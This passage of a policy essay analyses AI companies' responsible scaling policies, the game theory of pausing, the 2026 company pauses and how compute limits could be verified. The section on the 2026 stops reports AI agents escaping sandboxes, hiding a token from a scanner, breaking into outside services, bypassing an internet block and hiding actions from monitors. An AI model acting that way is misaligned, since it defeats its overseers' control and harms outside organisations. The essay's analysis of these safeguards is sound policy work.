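In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception, which allows it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

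OpenAI's exception is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception in one respect, because it depends on a release, which everyone can see, whereas Anthropic could act on a belief that a competitor was about to pass a threshold. But OpenAI itself judges whether its conditions are met, and staying more protective than a careless competitor may not require much.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. The company adds that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it sets out no procedure for deciding when others have done too little.

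### The critique from risk management

Simeon Campos, who had studied safety standards in nuclear power and other dangerous industries, criticized such exceptions in October 2023. He called METR's version the "white knight clause" because it lets a company race ahead on the grounds that it is more responsible than the others. He expected the clause to destroy any commitment that contained it, since no company considers itself the villain.

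Campos also complained that companies promise safety in their RSPs without defining it. In ordinary risk management, a company first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then searches systematically for things that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and reduces the risks until they fall within the limit. US nuclear regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic's first policy said only that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world. If "unlikely" can mean one in ten or one in a thousand, nobody can tell after an accident whether the company managed the risk badly or was unlucky.

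Campos informally polled forecasters and safety researchers he knew on the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, so their answers deserve little weight. They put it above 1%, and some as high as 5%. The absence of a catastrophe since Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections doesn't refute these estimates, because even at 5% a year, the chance of no catastrophe in a year and a half is about 93%. As a better test, Campos proposed that an independent body choose forecasters and risk experts to estimate how likely such a model was to be stolen and what would probably follow.

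Hubinger replied that he also thought existing RSPs were insufficient, but that writing them into law would make it easier to pass better rules later. Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that even an early policy like Anthropic's made a pause more likely if safeguards fell behind, but he did not regard voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. Other defenders called the first RSPs a "V1" that companies could improve faster than an industry revises its standards. Campos asked for an example of any industry in which that had happened within five years.

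Companies revised their safety policies quickly, and Anthropic had issued eight new versions of its own by July 2026. Some changes added outside scrutiny. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review of the company's risk reports. But the promise to pause became weaker. After the February revision, Hubinger wrote that the original case for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) had depended on turning them into regulation, that this had become extremely unlikely, and that people should now give that case less weight.

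A numerical limit on risk would have made Anthropic's retreat easier to see, but it would not have reduced the burden of pausing. To address that, Campos also suggested that companies promise to follow strict safety measures if all other large developers did the same, with reliable enforcement and an exemption from competition law. Anthropic's policy now contains a weaker version of this idea, without the enforcement.

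### When a contingent promise can hold

Two small games show when a promise to pause could work. In each, two companies choose at the same time whether to pause or race. The numbers represent how good the outcome is for a company, all things considered, and only their relative sizes matter.

| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other pauses | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
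| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing, whether or not its rival pauses. Racing earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A promise to pause if the rival pauses doesn't help unless somebody can enforce it, because each company gains by breaking it once the other has paused.

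In the stag hunt, a company that has seen its rival pause does best to pause too, because pausing earns it 4 and racing earns it 3. The promise needs no outside enforcement as long as each company can see what the other is doing. If they can't, a company can decide to race just because it fears its rival will. Suppose it thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*. Pausing then earns 4*p* on average, and racing earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1, so pausing is better only if *p* is above one half.

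Being left behind may be much worse than this. If a company that pauses alone gets −4 instead of 0, pausing is better only if *p* is above five-sixths. More rivals also make it harder to pause. Suppose a company has five rivals, each independently 85% likely to pause, and a single racer spoils the pause for everyone. The chance that all five pause is only 44%, so the company would race even in the original stag hunt, although each rival would probably pause.

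Appendix A fits the stag hunt fairly well. Anthropic will delay when it has strong evidence that its competitors are careful, which resembles pausing after seeing a rival pause. If a company has such a clear lead that it gets 2 for pausing alone instead of 0, pausing is better whatever the rival does, but only while the lead lasts. In a close race against a careless rival, racing is the better choice in both games, and the appendix doesn't require a delay in that case.

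It is unclear whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the others do, or a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the others will. Anything that makes racing alone less attractive moves them towards a stag hunt, such as a belief that an unsafe model would also destroy the company that built it. A company that thinks this danger is remote will still see a prisoner's dilemma and race. A competitor that would prefer a joint pause will expect this and race too. Anthropic's sincerity about safety is therefore not enough to sustain a pause.

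Karnofsky does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, and improving coordination was not one of his main goals for RSPs. This is in tension with the policy he led, in which Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. If he means that some competitors would race whatever Anthropic did, contingent promises are unlikely to make all the leading companies pause, and Anthropic would delay only when it was clearly ahead.

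### An unconditional pause without a law

In these games, a company that pauses loses the same amount of ground whether it stops because of a test or because it promised to stay below a fixed amount of computation. A voluntary moratorium is therefore no easier to keep than a promise to pause after a test, and a company that joins one loses ground immediately. This may be why no major developer accepted the six-month pause in 2023, whereas a dozen companies have adopted policies that restrict them mainly in the future.

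But a voluntary moratorium is harder to evade unnoticed. Under a conditional promise, a company can avoid stopping by deciding that its model falls just short of the threshold or that its safeguards are good enough. Under a moratorium, a company that wants to train past the fixed limit has to break its promise or openly withdraw it. Competitors can then respond sooner, which matters a great deal in the stag hunt.

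### What a law would change

A law can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both companies pause. Suppose every company that races must pay a fine worth 2 points. Racing then earns 2 instead of 4 if the rival pauses, and −1 instead of 1 if the rival races, so pausing is better in both cases. Any fine above 1 point is enough if the regulator catches every violation, but the fine must be above 2 if the regulator catches only half of them.

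Existing laws are much weaker. Williams and Freund note that RSPs helped to shape legislation in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, roughly the price of 32 H100 chips in 2025. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic wrote a separate document to meet its legal duties, so it is doubtful whether the law would hold it to any promise made only in its RSP.

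A conditional pause would bind a company only if a law took away the company's power to rewrite the condition and to judge whether a model has met it. Even then, the company could dispute the evidence, as OpenAI could have with METR's conflicting readings for GPT-5.6 Sol. The law could settle such disputes in advance by requiring the company to prove that its model has not met the condition. This would stop more training, including some harmless training.

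To enforce a legal moratorium, a court would mainly have to establish how much computation a company had used. The company would have less to argue about and would probably put more effort into getting the law repealed or the limit raised. A legislature can reverse its decision, as a board can, but it usually takes longer and has to act in public.

Neither kind of law changes the payoffs of a developer in a country that has not passed it. A government that makes its own companies pause can keep them from racing each other, but they may still get the lone pauser's 0 points if a foreign rival keeps training.

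## The company pauses of 2026 and what set them off

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in 2026, although no law required it and their written policies rarely did. These pauses are the best evidence so far of what makes a developer stop when stopping is expensive.

### Two close calls in 2025

Anthropic had come close to its ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons twice in the previous year. In February 2025 members of its safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready for release, might help someone make such a weapon. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, Amodei delayed the release even though competitors were rushing to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. After nearly a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was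 less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision to delay "painful".

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having to pause, because the threshold had prompted it to start strengthening its safeguards beforehand. Ideally, a responsible scaling policy should work this way.

### Eleven stops in 2026

The table lists the stops that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed or that journalists reported in 2026. RL is reinforcement learning.

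| When | What stopped, and what went on | What set it off | How long it lasted, and what ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: release of its Mythos model | The company's judgement | About four months |
| Before July | OpenAI: staff use of a model built for very long tasks | Incidents during that use | Length not given; ended after new tests and monitoring |
| July | OpenAI: running frontier models on research clusters with code execution or internet tools | The Hugging Face break-in | Resumed in stages as each workload became secure |
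| July to August | OpenAI: RL on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, while staff secured the training environments |
| August | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run; smaller runs went on | The company's judgement, after signs of misalignment | Until 28 August, when new requirements were in place |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: release of GPT-6 Astra, and work on it in insufficiently secure environments; other Astra work went on | A written threshold (Critical for cybersecurity) | About four weeks until release, after new safeguards |
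| Summer | Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments; other training went on | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: RL, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models | An agent got around an internet block | 11 days, ended after repairs and attempts to break the defences |
| September | OpenAI: planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of behaviour | Shelved |
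| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model; other research went on | The company's judgement | At least six weeks, longer if Anthropic is dissatisfied with progress |
| Disclosed in November | Anthropic: general release of some new frontier models | The company's judgement | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

### OpenAI's stops before September

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code, but this one often kept looking for a way out. Once, it spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post its results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, although it had been told to post them only on Slack, a workplace chat service. Another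 time, it split a secret access token into two pieces to get it past a scanner.

OpenAI's tests had not caught this kind of behaviour, so it paused internal use of the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions. It also built a monitor that can interrupt the work and that follows the whole session, because each step can look harmless on its own. OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have killed every process the model had permission to kill if it had not timed out. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July.

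That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other unnamed services. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. It also deactivated and encrypted an unreleased research prototype that had taken part in the break-in (OpenAI, 2026).

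OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. During the pause, staff secured the research environments and extended monitoring, which had not previously covered every run in which a model used tools. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation it covers, an expense that continued after the pause ended.

In August OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the break-in and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. By September it was describing the two-week pause as a response to the break-in, which had not involved Astra. The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. Heath (2026) reports in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that OpenAI was studying what Altman called "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August under stricter requirements, but four days later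 it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Only the stop that began on 7 August followed from a written threshold. After OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, it delayed the release and paused Astra workloads in any environment that did not meet its strictest security standard. Eleven days later, a significant number of those workloads were still paused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing progress on its own model because of cyber concerns.

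On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had indeed crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. The episode is fairly close to what supporters of a conditional pause want. OpenAI acted on a suspicion and resumed the affected work as it secured each environment. But the threshold never required OpenAI to halt Astra's training completely, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were sufficient.

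### Anthropic's summer pause

OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

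Anthropic also reassigned staff. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams, while pretraining researchers worked on safeguards and security. Product teams paused work on new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before its members could return to their usual work. These measures probably slowed Anthropic more than the halt in some RL environments did, because they took people away from work on new models and products.

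It is unclear whether Anthropic was following OpenAI. Anthropic's pause may have begun before OpenAI announced its own, and both companies had recently lost control of agents in cybersecurity tests. Both had also endorsed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, within hours of its publication. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. One of them, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, hoped that next time the companies would act before an incident forced them to.

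### OpenAI's September stop

The next incident came on 20 September. During a training task, an agent that was supposed to have no live internet access found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the system that looks up internet addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded.

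A monitor raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, although OpenAI's rule for critical alerts allowed only 30 minutes. The agent did little apparent harm in that time, but a more capable one could have done a great deal.

OpenAI then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model, whether for customers or for research. It is unclear from this wording whether pretraining also stopped, since models do not use tools at that stage. OpenAI also abandoned training of the model involved, although the reward system had correctly penalised its behaviour.

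The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October. OpenAI had promised to check that the gap was closed and test its defences further before resuming. In those tests, teams of agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws it found, but it did not disclose the resumption until 23 October.

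A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier that year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

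OpenAI also shelved a release while training was still paused. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company would not publicly release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In this case a test did lead to a stop, but OpenAI's framework sets thresholds only for what models can do and has none for how often a model oversteps its instructions.

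### How often a written threshold caused the stop

Of the eleven stops, one followed from a written threshold and five from incidents. The other five depended on the company's judgement, if the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts as a judgement based on tests. Including the delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 makes two threshold cases out of twelve, although tests found that Sonnet had not crossed the threshold.

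The count depends on how the events are divided. OpenAI's cluster shutdown, two-week pause and delayed large run all came after the Hugging Face break-in and could reasonably count as one stop. That would leave nine stops, still with only one triggered by a threshold. The stated causes come largely from the companies' own accounts, and OpenAI's account changed in emphasis between August and September.

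Thresholds have effects that this count leaves out, because it includes only stops. In May 2025, a threshold led Anthropic to strengthen its protections without stopping. Likewise, OpenAI has released a series of models since February 2026 that it treats as High in cybersecurity, strengthening its cyber safeguards with each launch. The count also leaves out any case in which a company should have stopped but decided that its model fell just short of a threshold. Measuring how reliably thresholds work would require knowing how many models had really crossed one, which outsiders cannot establish.

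Some pauses may also remain secret. OpenAI revealed that it had paused its long-running model only after the pause ended, and Amodei discussed the cost of holding back Mythos months after the model was released. If companies are more willing to report pauses that follow a public incident, because they would have to explain the incident anyway, the count overstates the share of pauses caused by incidents.

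The count shows that companies sometimes stop when no published threshold requires it, which is somewhat encouraging for anyone who feared that competition would rule out every voluntary pause. But five of the stops followed something an agent had already done, and only one followed from a capability threshold, which is less encouraging for a policy that relies on capability tests. A law that ordered a pause only when a model crossed one of the companies' current capability thresholds would have required few of these stops. To require more of them, the law would also have to cover incidents and failed safety assumptions, as OpenAI's guidelines for training runs already do.

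### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, and stressed that this latest delay was not a response to an incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic wants the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei does not regard this as a step towards a general pause, which he still calls "both infeasible and undesirable" (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

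He nevertheless considers six weeks "very substantial" because, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would use up almost half of it. The same delay would use up about 23% of a six-month lead, or 12% of a twelve-month lead. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

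The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will barely affect when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the project's model's median estimate of only two to three days, though he says the model probably underestimates the delay slightly.

The estimated delay is only two to three days largely because Anthropic has not stopped its research and development. Its researchers can still improve algorithms and run experiments with the models they have, and the training run that starts in January can use what they learn. They mainly lose the extra help that the new model would have given them if it had arrived six weeks earlier. Two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, which is about the delay one would expect if research ran that much slower for six weeks and then returned to its normal pace.

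A complete halt to research would lose far more progress than a pause in pretraining alone. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI describes METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI responsible for much of the increase. At that rate, six weeks without research would lose as much progress as twelve weeks would have the year before. But the AI systems that are speeding up the research can keep working during a pretraining pause.

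Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is thinking about Anthropic's competitive position and Lifland about when dangerous abilities arrive. A model that reaches customers six weeks late can lose a company sales even if its research falls only a few days behind. The delay could also be worthwhile even if it barely postpones those abilities, since Anthropic would reduce a serious risk if it used the time to prevent a theft of the weights. Lifland's estimate does not measure that benefit, and nobody outside the company can yet tell whether Anthropic will achieve it.

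Outsiders cannot easily check the delay itself either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. It also notes that Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, that it was delaying pretraining of a new model "for more than a month". The post accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is reasonable evidence that the delay is real, but weak evidence of its exact length.

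Investors showed little sign of concern. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's announcement, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy them that day anyway. Anthropic also kept releasing models, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

The pretraining delay therefore does not clearly refute Mowshowitz's prediction that Anthropic would not pause for an extended period at significant cost. Holding back Mythos comes closer to refuting it. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so from February to June. But this only delayed a release and did not require Anthropic to stop training stronger models.

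## Whether others would agree to stop, and how it could be checked

Anthropic held back Mythos on its own, but a longer stop would require its rivals to join in and somebody to check that they had. Supporters of conditional pauses have argued since 2023 that people will agree to them more readily than to unconditional moratoria, because nobody has to give up current work. Three years of polls, letters and official statements now allow a rough test of that argument.

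### How much support each kind of pause has

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper proposing that developers pause together after a worrying test result, cites a survey of 51 experts. In it, 93% agreed that AI labs "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Respondents could each set their own threshold for "sufficiently", so an expert who thinks today's models are already too dangerous could agree, as could one who expects no dangerous model for fifty years.

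A prohibition can be popular too. The organisers of the October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence reported that 64% of people polled agreed with it, while 5% supported the status quo. However, campaigners commissioned the poll, and the prohibition would end if certain conditions were met. It also concerns a technology that nobody has yet, so respondents could agree without giving up anything they use.

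These two results can't show which kind of pause is more popular, because they come from different people answering different questions. In a fair test, researchers would ask the same people about both kinds and mention a drawback, such as no better chatbots for five years.

The behaviour of companies and their employees is more informative. No major developer accepted the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for. The letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, had much more industry support. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that its signatories included senior executives, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. The letter, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the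 tools to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The letter asks nobody to stop anything, and it names neither a test that would trigger a slowdown nor a limit on training. Its success fits the argument that people agree more readily when they give up nothing today. But the letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident had shaken Altman, who told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The companies might have rejected the same letter in 2023, so its mild wording probably explains only part of its success.

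Anthropic had asked for something similar in June, when it argued that the world should have the option to pause frontier development. According to a Chinese account of the proposal from Fudan University, Anthropic relied partly on METR's time horizons, which had grown from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours. Amodei later called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". This does not contradict the proposal, which was for the option to pause, but it does show that a company that endorses the option may never support using it.

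In September Amodei proposed three steps towards a slower pace. Companies would first let in independent safety reviewers, then agree on safety standards within democratic countries, and eventually seek global agreements (Homeland Security News Wire, *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*). Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and OpenAI said it would follow (Los Angeles Times, *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). The first step is the only one a company can take without its rivals or a government.

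### Objections from smaller companies

NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) lists Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the executives who say they support slowing down, though they disagree on how. Smaller companies are more hostile. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. He expects that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today control the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, objects to "a blanket, privately coordinated slowdown" for much the same reason.

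How far they are right depends on the design of the pause. MIRI's cap would leave Astra in use and forbid anyone else from training its equal, so Bellamy's institute would stay behind for as long as the treaty lasted. His institute could catch up if governments instead set the cap at the size of the largest run so far. It could also do so under a conditional pause, which would stop the first company to reach a threshold while the others continued until they reached it too. That should make conditional pauses more attractive to smaller companies but less attractive to the leaders, who would lose their advantage while they waited. Anthropic and OpenAI have exceptions for reckless competitors, which protect the two companies against roughly that outcome.

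Private agreements also carry a legal risk. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that paid subscriptions would improve more slowly as a result. A government-ordered pause would probably avoid this risk, which gives companies a practical reason to want a law.

Some people who doubt the danger will still support preparing for a conditional pause. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs. If pacing becomes necessary, they want governments to define when automated AI research would pose severe risks. Beyond that threshold, governments would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.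 They also recommend investing now in ways to verify agreements between parties who distrust each other. People with these doubts seem very unlikely to support an immediate moratorium, but they are the kind of ally Karnofsky hoped to win with RSPs.

### What governments have said

The US government has so far rejected both kinds of pause. President Trump dismissed the risks and argued that existing US law already stops companies from creating dangerous technologies and punishes them for the damage they cause. NPR quotes him as writing of the fears about AI that "the only one that is happy about it is China". These objections apply whether a test or a fixed limit would trigger the slowdown. A conditional pause may be easier to accept in theory, but it has not persuaded Trump, who could veto either kind.

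Congress may be more receptive from January. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that the Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections and that some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee devoted to AI policy. Before the elections, many senior Democrats privately saw no advantage in proposing a law on frontier AI until the next Congress, according to the newsletter *AI Tech Brief*. Democrats also disagreed about data centres. One senior House Democrat had called for a freeze on building them, which would crudely limit computation, while moderates such as Josh Gottheimer wanted construction to continue so that the US could keep its lead over China.

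State lawmakers have gone further. In a September 2026 letter (New York State Assembly, 2026), the main sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged the labs to work together to pace development, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They were asking the companies to act, even though they had already used their own power to legislate.

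China's position is less clear. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that both the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, wants them to negotiate a freeze on training and releasing new models until both can ensure that AI cannot escape human control. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that neither country was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. The US has not made China a serious offer, so China's silence is poor evidence that it would refuse. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US could regulate AI without necessarily needing an agreement.

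Political opinion could also change quickly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about regulation at home and more so about international restraint, but expects that political will might grow dramatically as AI transforms the world. A conditional pause suits this possibility better in one respect, because governments could agree on the trigger before most people expect to need it, whereas a moratorium needs political will when it begins.

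### Whether RSPs displaced stronger measures

Even if a conditional pause is easier to agree on, campaigning for it could make a moratorium less likely. Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, argued this in October 2023. They claimed that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop, but publicly praised responsible scaling policies because they thought a stop was politically impossible. As a result, Leahy and Alfour said, politicians and investors heard that experts had found an acceptable way to continue.

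Leahy and Alfour gave two examples of how this worked against them. Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and METR had called RSPs a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. People had repeatedly told them that their view was a minority one even within AI safety. Leahy and Alfour said that people who agreed with them but stayed silent in public were lying, and singled out Paul Christiano.

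Forum replies to Leahy and Alfour mostly disputed the accusation of dishonesty. One commenter compared supporters of RSPs with someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance, which is honest as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another asked whether most people at the labs and their funders believed what Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. If they didn't, their silence was ordinary disagreement. These replies don't answer the practical half of the charge, because a campaign can displace a stronger measure even if everyone involved is honest.

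Christiano, who published his own views that month, expected RSPs to make regulation easier because they would show lawmakers what companies could already do, make serious precautions seem normal, and give the public something specific to criticise and improve. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had expected them to make regulation harder. He also said he had mostly seen people propose RSPs where the likely alternative was less action. A commenter replied that RSPs would do harm by creating a false impression of safety and distracting lawmakers from other measures.

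Later events give Christiano a fair amount of support. RSPs helped shape later laws, as he had hoped. The sponsors of the American state laws have since asked for coordinated pacing, so passing a milder measure evidently did not satisfy them. No government adopted a moratorium in the six months after March 2023, its best-known opportunity, even though Anthropic did not publish the first RSP until the last days of that period.

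Leahy and Alfour can reply that lawmakers who wrote RSPs into law might otherwise have passed something stronger, though nobody can observe that alternative. Their criticism also became stronger in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Anyone who had given up on a moratorium because companies had promised to stop then lost one of the promises they had relied on.

### What an inspector would need

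Under either kind of pause, each government will want evidence that the others are complying. The inspectors' work differs a great deal between a stop triggered by tests and an unconditional moratorium.

| What the inspector has to establish | Ban on large training runs | Pause triggered by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI chips are | Needed for nearly all of them | Needed as well, to rule out undeclared models |
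| What the chips are doing | No training, or only small approved runs | Every training run is one the developer has declared |
| What a model can do | Not needed to enforce the ban | Access to the weights, including a version that does not refuse |
| Whether testers tried hard enough | Not needed | Needed, and difficult to measure |
| Whether the rule has been broken | A count of operations | A judgement about risk |

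If China agreed to stop at a dangerous test result, the US would want to know that Chinese testers had seen every strong model in the country, not only the ones China had disclosed. A conditional pause between countries that distrust each other therefore needs most of the checks that a ban needs, plus the testing. Inside one country, a regulator can rely more on what companies declare, because it can search their offices and protect employees who report a secret project.

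The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computation is a good thing to inspect because it can be measured and only a few companies have enough of it for frontier training. According to the brief, inspectors can verify, now or soon, where computing resources are and how much of them goes to training. It also lists compliance with safety evaluations as verifiable, but an inspector can confirm that a company ran an agreed test without knowing whether the test would have revealed the danger.

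### Finding the chips

MIRI's draft treaty begins with a search for existing chips. Intelligence agencies and police in each country would look for them using sales records, compulsory reports, tips from whistleblowers, data on electricity use and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each side would assume the other was hiding chips. They also think tracking only new chips is not enough, even if these soon outnumber the old ones, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, however small a share of the world's supply that is.

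Governments would then move the chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, while engineers worked on tamper-resistant devices that could later replace some visits. The US and China would each keep their own means of checking, so neither would have to trust the treaty's staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because a secret data centre would be difficult to find.

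Large training runs are harder to hide than small ones. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need up to 70 megawatts, even before cooling. To keep a project of that size secret, a developer would have to hide a large power supply and large buildings, and many employees would have to keep quiet. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that states could probably detect and monitor every relevant data centre as long as frontier training takes more than 100,000 chips.

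A run that just exceeds MIRI's limit would be much harder to detect. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 130 H100s, which would draw only some 90 kilowatts and could be hidden in an office building. The Astra run was at least a thousand times larger, even if its chips were no faster than H100s. For a while, missing one such small run would be less serious, because a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would not be a superintelligence and would be weaker than many models people could keep using.

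That reassurance gradually disappears as algorithms improve, because a secret project would need fewer chips to match Astra. The next table shows how many of today's chips it would need in a run of the same length, starting from 100,000.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 30,000 | 13,000 | 1,700 |
| 2-fold | 12,500 | 3,100 | 100 |
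| 3-fold | 3,700 | 410 | 2 |

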